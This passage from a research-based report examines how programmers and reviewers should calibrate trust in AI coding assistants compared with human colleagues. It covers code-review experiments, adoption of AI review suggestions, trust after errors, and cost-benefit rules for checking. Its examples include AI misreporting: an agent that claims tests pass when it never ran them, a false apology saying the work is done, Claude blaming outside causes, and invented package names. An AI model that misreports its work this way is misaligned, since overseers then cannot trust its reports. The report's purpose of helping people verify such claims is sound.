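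Gai and colleagues (2025) studied code review at a large Chinese technology company. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers there rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, a penalty of 0.31 standard deviations. Reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves imposed a larger penalty (0.46), while adopters imposed almost no penalty (0.02).

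Butler and colleagues then tested for the penalty among people who nearly all used AI. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. Three contained bugs from earlier experiments, and the fourth had none. The researchers added a sentence to each commit message, the short note that accompanies a change, stating whether AI had assisted with the code. They also listed the author as either a Level 1 (junior) engineer or a principal engineer. They shuffled these labels so that each piece of code appeared under every combination.

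The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. On a standardised scale, the estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was a drop of 0.034, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.130 to a rise of 0.061. A penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company would have been a drop of about 0.28, well outside the interval.

The results from the two companies are consistent. Only 41% of the Chinese company's engineers had adopted AI. If the same share of reviewers had adopted it, with those 41% imposing a penalty of 0.02 standard deviations and the other 59% a penalty of 0.46, the average would be 0.28, close to the 0.31 that Gai and colleagues found. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally. The same two penalties would average 0.03 there, too small for the experiment to detect.

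This doesn't prove that using AI removes the penalty. Engineers who already thought well of AI may have been quicker to adopt it. If so, persuading sceptical reviewers to use an assistant might not change their ratings. The two companies also differ in much more than their rates of adoption.

Some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the sentence about AI, which would have made any effect look smaller. The researchers did not ask them to recall it. At least some had noticed, since engineers mentioned AI in optional written feedback for 28 of 238 reviews with the AI label and 7 of 236 without it.

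Seniority, in contrast, affected ratings of both the code and the author. Reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it. Labelling the author a principal engineer raised ratings of the author's competence by 0.178 on the standardised scale and ratings of the code by 0.148. These effects are fairly small, and a one-grade gap would probably produce smaller ones.

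Checking could therefore slip with a senior colleague for reasons unrelated to AI. The experiment shows that opinions shifted, but not that checking did. Reviewers left about as many comments on senior engineers' code as on junior engineers', and the number of comments doesn't show whether they found the bugs.

A similar difference appears in everyday reviews. Butler and colleagues cite an analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineers had 62% lower odds of facing strong resistance than junior ones. Some of that gap must come from better code or different tasks. By a rough calculation, the bias in the Microsoft experiment could explain about a third of the gap, though the two studies measured different things.

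A colleague's record is reasonable evidence, because some people do make fewer mistakes. But a reviewer can't tell from seniority whether a colleague tested what this function does after a timeout. A reviewer who would ask a junior engineer or an AI assistant for the test log has the same reason to ask a principal engineer when an error would have serious consequences.

### Autonomous agents and people who use AI

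An AI label can mean that a machine produced the code by itself or that a person used AI and remains responsible for the result. A reviewer who wants to know why an invoice function stops after three attempts can ask the colleague who wrote it with an assistant, but if an agent opened the pull request, there may be no person who knows.

| Study | What the AI label meant | What the researchers measured | Effect of the AI label |
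|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A machine wrote the code | Acceptance of pull requests | Slightly lower acceptance |
| Tang and colleagues | Copilot generated the code | Bugs fixed | More bugs fixed than with no information |
| Singh and colleagues | An AI proposed the revision | Acceptance of right and wrong revisions | No supported effect |
| Gai and colleagues | An engineer used AI | Rated competence of the engineer | Lower ratings from non-adopters |
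| Butler and colleagues | An engineer used AI | Ratings of the code and its author | None detected |

The results do not vary consistently with the type of label. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and dates, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of autonomy. To test this directly, researchers could show reviewers the same code, labeled as the work of a person, a person using AI or an autonomous agent, and count the planted bugs found under each label.

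It isn't obvious whether reviewers would be more suspicious of work labeled as done by a person using AI or by an autonomous AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing. They argue that people trust someone who discloses using AI less than an autonomous AI doing the same task, because shared authorship makes it less clear who is responsible. Butler and colleagues found no penalty for disclosure, but they did not include an autonomous agent for comparison.

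These results may therefore not apply to a team's own labels. The Microsoft result suggests there is little stigma when engineers who use AI every day disclose that they had AI help. It doesn't show how those engineers would treat a pull request from an agent, and a lack of stigma doesn't mean they would find the errors.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers report being more suspicious of changes produced mostly by AI. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking matching questions about pull requests by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. For the AI-generated requests, 64.9% reported lower initial trust, 24.3% the same and 10.9% higher.

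Many also said they would demand stronger evidence before approving an AI-authored change:

| Reported practice | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often settles approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Own reasoning through the critical cases is what most often settles approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
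| Would stop reviewing if ownership were unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Fewer reviewers treated tests as enough to approve an AI-authored change than a human-authored one, yet more said they would run or inspect tests when checking difficult logic in the AI's change (65.0% against 52.1%). Reviewers may find tests useful but doubt that an AI's tests cover the right cases. For example, a test that checks only whether the retry setting equals three would pass even if the program never retried.

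About 78% of these practitioners had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests, and the gap in trust was at most slightly smaller among those who had reviewed more. The Microsoft experiment found no penalty, possibly because its label described a person who had help, whereas the survey asked about code that AI had mostly written. The survey also asked about trust and standards of evidence, while the experiment measured ratings of particular code.

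The survey may have widened the gap by putting both versions of each question on the same page, always with the human version first, which invited respondents to compare them. Respondents may also have pictured different kinds of changes, such as a small fix by a trusted colleague and a sprawling one by an agent. Their answers show how they think about the two situations but don't isolate the effect of AI authorship.

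By their own account, distrust did not lead respondents to use more kinds of checks. They chose an average of 2.90 ways to verify difficult logic in AI-authored changes and 3.03 in human-authored ones. For AI-authored changes, they said they relied less on the author's reasoning and more on tests, and 20.5% said they would rewrite some or all of the logic themselves, compared with 11.1% for human-authored changes.

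*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper based on the same survey, found that reviewers did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. They wanted a limited change with a clear purpose, tests beyond the automated build, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. A programmer submitting AI-written code can supply all of these before asking for a review.

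Project records suggest that this kind of review often doesn't happen. The companion paper cites an analysis by Duma and colleagues (2026), who found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. When there is a review, automated agents do a substantial part of it, and people often steer the agent instead of inspecting the code independently. Even when no review is recorded, a developer may have checked the code before opening the request.

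*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that once a review conversation began, human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. But longer conversations are not necessarily more careful. In one, an agent offered to do something it could not do, and the reviewer spent part of the exchange sorting that out.

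### How distrust and light checking coexist

The reviewers' stated distrust and the students' quick acceptance of Copilot's suggestions don't show that people say one thing and do another, because the two studies involved different people doing different work. The survey respondents were mostly experienced practitioners answering questions about approving a whole change. The students in the live experiment made many small decisions in 45 minutes, with no real users to suffer from a mistake.

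A programmer could trust an AI assistant less than a colleague and still check neither's work, because a check takes time whether or not the programmer trusts the author. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programmer believes 10% of the assistant's suggestions and 5% of the colleague's are wrong. A check takes ten minutes and always finds an error, while an uncaught error takes an hour to fix later. Skipping the check then leads to an average of six minutes of fixing per suggestion from the assistant and three per suggestion from the colleague. Both are less than the ten minutes a check takes, so it makes sense to check neither.

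If an uncaught error would waste eight hours, the averages rise to 48 and 24 minutes, and the programmer should check both suggestions. The difference in trust changes the decision only for errors that would waste between 100 and 200 minutes, when the programmer should check the assistant's suggestion but not the colleague's. Making checks quicker can therefore do more than urging programmers to be sceptical. If a ready-made test cut the check to two minutes, it would be worth checking both suggestions even for the one-hour error.

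Distrust of AI also has no effect when people do not know they are reading AI code, as with most of the uninformed participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment. A reviewer who would block an AI-written change they were unsure about may review the same change normally if it is submitted under a colleague's name.

People may also misreport what influences them. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of pull requests by Ford and colleagues (2019), in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture but only 2% reported doing so. The result is about participants' attention to the author rather than how thoroughly they checked the code, but it is a reason to be cautious about reviewers' accounts of how they decide.

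A team can measure the gap in its own checking without relying on anyone's memory. It could pick 20 recent AI-assisted changes and 20 human-written ones of similar size and risk, then look for evidence that someone ran the relevant test or asked about the difficult part. A sample this small would show only large differences, and the method would miss checks that left no record, but the team would still learn more than it would from a survey question about trust.

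### Why programmers adopt few of an AI reviewer's suggestions

AI agents also review code and suggest changes, but developers adopt a much smaller share of their suggestions than of human reviewers'. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source GitHub projects between 2022 and 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 from human reviewers. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit made the same line more similar to the suggestion and the change stayed in the merged code.

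The adoption rates imply that developers adopted about 14,600 AI suggestions and 14,500 human ones, so the gap between the rates does not prove algorithm aversion. The agents made many more suggestions that developers did not use. Agents proposed code in 56.6% of the conversations they started, compared with 20.8% for human reviewers, who may have saved their suggestions for changes they thought mattered.

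Low adoption can result from poor suggestions or from developers rejecting good ones. Suppose developers adopt 80% of worthwhile suggestions and 10% of the rest, whoever makes them. This would produce the observed rates if 66% of human suggestions and 9% of AI suggestions were worthwhile. But 66% of AI suggestions could also be worthwhile if developers adopted only 20% of those and still 10% of the rest. Both cases give an AI adoption rate of about 16.6%, but only the second involves more under-reliance on AI than on human partners.

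The reasons developers gave offer some support for the first explanation. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect, for example because they would have broken the build. In another 24.0%, the agent had found a real problem, but the developer fixed it differently. These cases count as failures if only adopted suggestions are tallied as successes, although the agent's comment may have helped.

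However, this sample leaves out suggestions that nobody answered. More than 85% of the conversations that agents started ended after the agent's first comment. Developers may have read those comments and correctly dismissed them, or never read them. The agents also wrote 29.6 tokens (words or parts of words) per line of code reviewed, compared with 4.1 for people, which may have discouraged developers from reading to the end.

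Human reviewers have another advantage that does not depend on the quality of their suggestions, because a colleague who can withhold approval is harder to ignore than an automated comment. Some developers may therefore adopt a colleague's suggestion just to get the change merged. Human reviewers also know things about the project that an agent may not, such as which class the team recently renamed. Developers adopted 75.8% of the human suggestions that passed on this kind of knowledge.

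Adopting a suggestion doesn't make it a good one. On average, adopted AI suggestions added more branches and statements to the code than adopted human ones. The increases were small, at 0.22 statements per AI suggestion against 0.11 per human suggestion, and some extra branches may have handled errors that the original code ignored. But a team that adopts many such suggestions could gradually make its code harder to review, and Singh and colleagues found that people accept more wrong revisions when code is complex.

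A team could check whether it is rejecting good advice by testing a random sample of the AI suggestions it did not adopt, including those nobody answered, against the code as it was when each suggestion was made. If most are wrong or unnecessary, the low adoption rate reflects sound judgment, and the team should configure the agent to comment less. If many are right, developers are missing useful warnings, and the team should check whether they are reading the comments.

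## Adjusting reliance after an AI or a human error

People tend to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes, though the gap depends on what they expected of each. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving programmers the same planned errors from an AI and a human partner, so we can only infer from other tasks that it holds in programming. A single error is weak evidence against a partner with a long record of checked work, but much stronger evidence against a kind of claim the programmer has rarely checked, so reliance on that kind of claim should fall more.

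### Forecasts by a model and by a person

The main evidence comes from five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, usually their own. The fourth experiment is closer to working with a colleague, because its 354 participants chose between the model and another person. Before choosing, they saw 15 forecasts by the model, 15 by the other person, both sets or neither, along with the true results. The chosen forecaster then estimated how well ten business students had done, and the participant earned a dollar for each estimate within five percentiles of the truth.

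The model was better, missing by 23 percentiles on average while the human forecasters missed by 27. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, and this held even for those who had watched it beat the person. Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5:

| Forecasts the participant had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in the person |
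|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.30 | 3.11 |
| The person's only | 3.28 | 2.79 |
| The model's only | 2.86 | 3.01 |
| Both | 2.87 | 2.97 |

On average across the rows, seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model by about 0.4 points, while seeing the person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person by about 0.2 points.

Seeing a model forecast can moderately reduce how often people choose it. In an experiment with 1,036 people, the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, and participants made nearly twice as much error as the model. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it forecast chose the model, compared with 55% of those who had.

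Participants erred in how they compared the two forecasters, not in losing confidence in the model. In the fourth experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 53% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 38%. The bonuses the model would have earned imply a true rate of about 18%, so seeing its errors made people's estimates more accurate. Estimates for the person fell less, from 45% to 37%, although the true rate was about 14%.

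In six later experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is compatible with the earlier result if people start out favouring algorithms and rely on them less after seeing them make errors. The top row of the table fits that explanation, since participants who had seen nothing were more confident in the model.

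How harshly people judge an algorithm's errors also depends on who they think normally makes the decision. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, again found stronger reactions to an algorithm's errors than to a person's. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) found that their 1,199 participants judged algorithms more harshly than people when told that people conventionally made the decision. The difference was much smaller or absent when participants were told that algorithms conventionally made it. If the same holds for code, harsher judgments of AI errors should fade in teams where AI writes most of it.

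Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti have since proposed that people may not dislike algorithms as such. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, they suggest that people accept a greater risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of excellent ones, which human forecasts offer because they vary more. The 2015 data don't fit this explanation well, because participants in the airline experiment thought the model was more likely to be exactly right. The preference would also be a poor guide to routine code, where a very bad retry function loses invoices and a brilliant one is worth little more than an adequate one.

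Unlike these forecasters, who had to accept all of the model's answers or none, programmers can nearly always edit the AI's code. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output.

### Mistakes in front of programmers

The closest thing to a matched comparison in computing is a tutoring study, *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026). The researchers gave 27 computer science students two text chats about what short pieces of Python code did. They told the students one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same researcher typed both tutors' messages.

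The tutor made some mistakes, such as marking a correct answer wrong. In interviews, students described five such incidents with the supposed AI and five with the supposed human. A mistake lowered their opinion of the tutor, but they usually played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. Their reactions did not differ consistently between the two labels. One student excused the "AI" by saying that AI doesn't remember much, and another excused the "human" by saying that humans make mistakes.

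The study shows that students can forgive both AI and human partners and give different reasons for each. It can't establish that students react the same way to both, because it covers ten unplanned incidents, the mistakes differed from one another, and the researcher who had played the tutor analysed the interviews.

Older research on automated repair leaves the direction of any bias less certain. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020) showed 51 experienced programmers code repairs made by people and by GenProg, a tool that inserts, deletes and replaces statements until a program passes its tests. The programmers trusted the human repairs more and were more willing to reuse them. That preference may have been justified, because the repairs differed and a person can notice faults that the tests miss.

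In an earlier experiment by Ryan and colleagues (2019), which Alarcon and colleagues describe, participants saw the same GenProg repairs, but some were told that a person had made them. Trust in the supposed person fell, while trust in the tool stayed level. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that GenProg's changes violated participants' expectations because they looked unlike anything a human would write. A strange edit may therefore reduce trust in a colleague more than trust in a tool. Because the repairs worked, this experiment also did not test how errors affect trust.

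Expectations could explain much of the disagreement among these results. People will react strongly to an error that violates their expectations, such as a mistake by a model they expected to be nearly perfect or a senseless edit by a colleague they expected to make sensible ones. A programmer who feels unusually let down by an error can ask whether the partner has become less reliable or the earlier expectation was too high.

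### How far confidence falls and how slowly it returns

A confident error also makes later expressions of confidence less useful. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, using a betting game and a simulated question-answering system. Participants saw 60 questions, each with the system's answer and a confidence figure. They bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was correct, then found out if it was. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't look up the answers.

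In normal operation, the system was right 70% of the time. It displayed 45% to 85% confidence when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong, so its confidence was a useful guide to whether it was right. One group saw only normal operation. Another saw ten normal questions, then five on which the system was always wrong and displayed 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal questions.

The group that saw the confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the undisturbed group. It also judged fewer of the answers correctly, 78% compared with 89%. When the researchers compared each person's bets before and after the errors, they estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. A third group saw correct answers with very low confidence, and its bets fell less.

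Further runs varied the number of confident errors in a row:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ |

After one error, bets fell by an estimated half a cent, which could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24). The drop was clear after three or more errors, but it did not grow after more than five. Bets barely recovered by the end of the game, even though participants in several groups became better at judging the answers.

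The five misleading questions made up a third of the first 15 but only a twelfth of all 60, so someone who weighted every question equally would have regained most of their confidence by the end. Participants may have feared another bad run, which would have been reasonable because they didn't know why the first one had happened. The bets also measured participants' confidence in their own ability to judge the system, so a low bet might reflect doubt that they could tell when it was wrong more than a belief that it usually was.

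Confident errors in one subject also reduced trust in the other, though by less. When only the trivia questions or only the mathematics questions had confident errors, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Some spillover makes sense for a coding assistant, because a false report about tests is a reason to question its other reports, though a weaker reason to doubt its variable names.

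In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance by how much people would pay to use an AI tool. The 577 participants, all US adults, watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

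A person who cared only about average winnings and expected the same success rate would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents, compared with 20 in this benchmark, so people reacted too little to the difference between a good tool and a mediocre one. They undervalued the good tool most. The benchmark is rough because participants had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their own skill, or may have disliked gambling.

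The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to do more harm than failures on hard ones, but the difference was only about a cent and could have been due to chance. Programmers may be similarly unmoved when an assistant that handles difficult refactoring miscounts the items in a list, but neither experiment studied programmers or gave participants a human partner for comparison. Both experiments took place in a single session, whereas programmers may use an assistant for months.

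Losing trust may not make programmers more cautious. In the only study here that involved programmers, by Gardella and colleagues, the trust of 27 novices did not predict their use of Copilot's output. The estimate for each extra point of trust, on a ten-point scale, ranged from about 10% fewer acceptances to 8% more. Novices who finished about three tasks in a block roughly kept their initial trust, while those who finished fewer lost some.

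The researchers suggest that accepting a suggestion took little effort or risk, because participants had ready-made tests and could undo any change. A novice who distrusted the AI could accept a suggestion, run the tests and delete the code if the tests failed. Accepting suggestions this readily would be dangerous in work without good tests. After catching an error, a programmer therefore does better to decide which claims to check next than to rely on general wariness.

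### What an error reveals about each partner

The same mistake is stronger evidence about future work if its cause is likely to persist. Suppose a colleague writes an invoice function and leaves out the retry setting. If they left it out because someone interrupted them, the mistake is a poor guide to next week's code. But if they believe the library retries by itself, they will leave out retries everywhere until someone corrects them.

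An assistant's errors can also be accidental or systematic, and a programmer can find out which by asking the same question in five fresh sessions. An error that appears once may be an accident of how the model generated that answer, while one that appears four times probably comes from the model or from something misleading in the code. This test does not work on a colleague, who would remember being asked before. Some errors recur across products, such as the 104 invented package names that all five models in Churilov's study produced.

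Participants in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues rated human forecasters better than a forecasting model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right that the model would not change, but the humans barely improved either. In the second experiment, 206 people missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles on 15 forecasts with feedback, and by 28.6 on the next ten. Forecasting students' success is hard to learn from 15 examples, but a colleague can learn from one correction that the library does not retry. It is reasonable to forgive a person's error because they will learn from it, if the feedback they get is enough to teach them.

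A correction typed into an AI assistant's chat normally stays available for the rest of that conversation. Whether it affects later sessions depends on whether the tool has a memory feature or the programmer has saved the correction in a file of project instructions. *Good Vibrations?* (2025) cites an analysis of 500 AI-assisted programming sessions in which users routinely assumed that the model could remember past sessions or verify that its code was usable. Even a saved correction can fail to change the output, which the programmer can check by repeating the request that caused the error in a new session. An automated test that fails when retries are missing is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the assistant's memory, and it also catches the same omission in a colleague's code.

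A colleague can answer for an error in a way an assistant cannot, because they can explain what they assumed and where else they assumed it, and they have a reputation to protect. One developer quoted in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) did not trust AI answers enough "to hang my reputation on it" and always looked for corroboration elsewhere. Another trusted heavy users of AI "much less" to know exactly what their code was doing. An assistant's error can therefore also reduce trust in the person who submitted it.

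Rahman and colleagues describe reviewing AI-authored code as a problem of "evidence-ownership", meaning that reviewers need to know who can back up the claims behind a change. Responsibility may be spread across the person who wrote the prompt, the person who submitted the code and whoever maintains it later. They also cite Alami and colleagues, who found that peer review can turn individual responsibility into a shared one, and that this mutual accountability becomes harder to sustain when a language model does the reviewing. For the invoice function, the practical answer is to name one person who will respond if retries fail in production, which gives that person a reason to find out whether the assistant's mistake was isolated.

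### Apologies and explanations

When told about the missing retries, an assistant will often reply with something like "You're right, I apologise. I've fixed the retry logic and all tests pass." The apology may make the exchange more pleasant, but the rest of the message is a new claim that the work is done, and it needs the same check as the old one.

In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on apologies by robots, chatbots and other AI systems. They distinguish three functions of an apology: comforting the person affected, showing that the offender accepts a standard of conduct, and giving information about what happened. Results on trust are mixed. In one experiment they cite, an apology restored a robot's likeability but did much less for its perceived intelligence, which makes sense because an apology doesn't make a robot more capable.

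An explanation can help trust recover even if it does little to reduce the initial drop. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused a request for help halfway through. Half saw only "I'm busy", while the other half learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. On a ten-point scale, trust fell from 8.1 to 4.3 without the explanation and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, trust had returned to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it.

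The study was small and concerned a justified refusal, so it may not apply to a false claim about code. Players could not tell that the explanation was true, so a false one might well have been as effective. Webb and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a robot strayed from its instructions and gave various excuses. Blaming outside causes repaired trust best. If programmers respond the same way, explanations that place the fault elsewhere, such as "the payment service was down", will reassure them most easily. Claude's false explanation of the missing file in Leith's record also placed the fault elsewhere.

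An apology or explanation should affect reliance only if it helps predict the next error. If an assistant apologises after every correction, it does so whether or not the error will recur, so the apology shouldn't change the programmer's estimate of how likely that is. A programmer can test this by "correcting" a claim they know to be true. If the assistant apologises for that too, its apologies carry very little information.

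A specific explanation of an error can be more useful than a general admission such as "I should have been more careful" because it makes predictions that the programmer can check. Suppose the assistant explains that it added a retry setting but never checked whether any code used it. If that is how the error arose, other settings added in the same session may also be unused, and the programmer can search for them in a minute or two. Finding any would support the explanation and uncover more bugs. If the search finds none, the explanation could still be true, but the programmer has no new reason to believe it.

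A colleague's response to an error should also be judged by whether it makes a repeat less likely. A colleague can apologize sincerely without helping the team work out which other functions to inspect. Adding the missing test and reviewing their other network code does reduce the chance of a repeat, as it does when a programmer has the assistant take the same steps and checks the result.

### Updating after one error

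A programmer can decide how much an error should matter by keeping a running count of correct and false claims. The count starts with *a* correct claims and *b* false ones, some observed and some standing in for a prior belief. The expected accuracy is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each verified correct claim adds one to *a*, and each false one adds one to *b*. The resulting belief is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*).

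Suppose a programmer's overall trust in an assistant is Beta(18, 2), equivalent to 18 correct claims in 20. If the next claim is false, expected accuracy falls from 18/20 to 18/21, or from 90% to 86%.

A programmer who has hardly ever checked the AI's reports about test runs may still expect them to be 90% accurate, perhaps because published rates for other claims are about that high. This belief has little evidence behind it, so Beta(4.5, 0.5) gives it the weight of only five claims. One false report changes the distribution to Beta(4.5, 1.5) and lowers expected accuracy from 90% to 75%.

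| Belief | Before the error | After the error | Verified correct claims needed to return to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, Beta(18, 2) | 90% | 86% | 9 |
| Reports of test runs, Beta(4.5, 0.5) | 90% | 75% | 9 |

Both beliefs need nine correct claims to recover, because at 90% accuracy one error offsets nine successes. Trust in a reliable partner, whether a colleague or an assistant, should therefore return much more slowly than it falls. Two good answers are too few to restore a programmer's trust fully, but thirty verified answers with no new errors should make the programmer less wary.

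Claims that nobody checked don't count as successes, even if the work went smoothly. If the programmer checks only claims that look suspicious, the count will understate the assistant's accuracy. Four false statements that stem from one misreading of the code are closer to one error than to four. Old evidence is less informative after a major model update, so a programmer might then halve both numbers, turning Beta(18, 2) into Beta(9, 1). Expected accuracy stays at 90%, but the next error would lower it to 82% instead of 86%.

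Correcting a colleague can have a similar effect. If they now understand why the function never retried, their earlier record on network code partly reflects a misunderstanding they no longer have. The programmer can give the old error less weight once the colleague has handled a similar case correctly.

A lower estimate of the assistant's accuracy does not mean that the programmer would do better alone. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave some of their 249 participants a tutorial that corrected their answers to logic questions and showed that an AI adviser could be wrong. Participants who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately and did worse, possibly because the tutorial left them feeling superior to the AI. An assistant whose estimated accuracy on some type of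 claim has fallen to 75% may still be right more often than a tired programmer whose accuracy is 70%, and abandoning it altogether raises longer-term problems.

### When a check is worth the time

The updated estimate matters because it can change what the programmer does. The earlier example of a ten-minute check assumed that checking always finds the error. Few checks are that good, so one is worth making when

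(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss if missed) > cost of checking.

The loss from missing an error is the extra time or harm caused by finding it later. A check can miss errors. For example, a test that makes the network fail only once will not reveal that the program gives up on the second failure.

If a check takes 6 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes 60 minutes, checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 6/(0.8 × 60), or 12.5%.

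| Belief | Chance of error | Average time saved by checking | Worth 6 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 10% | 4.8 minutes | No |
| After one error, all claims | 14.3% | 6.9 minutes | Yes |
| After one error, reports of test runs | 25% | 12 minutes | Yes |

One error is enough to make checking worthwhile in both cases, but only narrowly for claims in general. If the check found only half of the errors, the threshold would be 20%, and it would be worth checking reports of test runs but not other claims. This is why it helps to keep separate estimates for different types of claim. A single estimate of 86% would lead to too little checking of test reports and, in many cases, too much checking of other claims.

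Checking can be worthwhile even before any error occurs if a missed error would waste many hours or the check is quick. If a missed fault in payment code would waste eight hours, the same 6-minute check saves time on average whenever the chance of error exceeds about 1.6%. A ten-second registry lookup always exposes a nonexistent package name. If missing one would waste an hour, the lookup saves time on average when more than one name in 360 is invented. In Churilov's tests, even the best model invented names at a rate well above that.

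Checking also provides the evidence a programmer needs to check less. Starting from the estimates after the error, three verified correct claims bring the overall chance of error back to the 12.5% threshold. For reports of test runs, it takes six. The rule ignores this benefit, so it slightly undervalues checks on types of claim the programmer knows little about. It also considers only time, so an error that exposes customers' data needs a different calculation and probably a second reviewer.

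### What to do after catching a false claim

Suppose a programmer finds from the invoice function's log that the agent never ran the tests it reported as passing. The urgent task is to recheck whatever depended on that claim, including the merged function, later changes that call it, and decisions that assumed it worked, such as telling the finance team that they could switch off the old system. The project's history shows which changes came afterwards. The programmer should start with those that could do the most harm, and run the missing tests on both the original change and the current code, because a later edit may have hidden a fault or added another.

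Other claims in the same message need checking too, since they may come from the same misunderstanding. In this case, checking them would uncover the unused retry setting. If a colleague made the false claim, asking what they believed at the time may lead to the affected code faster than a search. An assistant's answer to the same question may also help, but it needs to be verified.

The programmer should next identify the type of claim that failed. "All tests pass" reported finished work, while "the function now retries" described how the code behaves. The type should cover likely repeats without casting doubt on unrelated work. To find its limits, the programmer can check a few similar claims, such as whether the agent ran the formatter and the security scan that it listed in other messages. If those reports are accurate, the problem may be confined to tests. If they are also false, the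 programmer should distrust all of the agent's reports of commands it has run.

The programmer should then check that type of claim more closely. They might require the log before merging a change based on a reported test run, and add an automated build that runs the tests independently of the agent. They should also save the correction in the project's instructions and try the same request in a fresh session. With the figures in the example above, routinely checking these reports would be worthwhile until six in a row had proved accurate, when it would only break even. If opening the log takes a few seconds, it is worth doing every time.

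## Avoiding over-trust and abandonment over months of use

Programmers who use an assistant for months do not reliably learn to match their trust to how often it is right. They can't learn from errors they don't notice, and they are poor judges of how much time the tool saves them. The evidence on long-term use is thin because researchers have mostly observed reliance for about an hour and used questionnaires to study longer periods.

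### From one hour to six months

Reliance can grow within an hour even while stated trust falls. In *Take It, Leave It, or Fix It*, Qian and Wexler (2024), both at Google, observed 76 software engineers taking a ten-question exam on Java coding style. For half of the questions, participants could first use only Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, then revise their answer using documentation and search engines. For the other half, they had documentation and search engines first and Bard second. They saw the right answer after each question.

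Engineers at every level of expertise relied more on Bard as the exam went on, especially novices. Yet some said they wanted to use it less, and their questionnaire answers showed less trust at the end than at the start.

Their growing reliance may have been reasonable. Bard answered 7.5 questions correctly on average when the researchers gave it each question with all its options, while the participants averaged 4.9. But the exam software prevented participants from copying the options, so they often asked Bard whether one particular answer was right, and Bard tended to agree. Current assistants are far more capable than Bard, so these scores are only of historical interest. The gap between what people said and what they did is another reason not to infer reliance from stated trust.

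The same tool can move people's trust in opposite directions over ten days. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 advanced computer science students, about half of whom had never used Copilot. The students rated their trust before and after an 80-minute lecture with demonstrations, and again after a 10-day project in which each used Copilot to add the same feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

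| Change in trust, by students' own account | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Stayed the same | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Fell | 16.9% | 36.6% |

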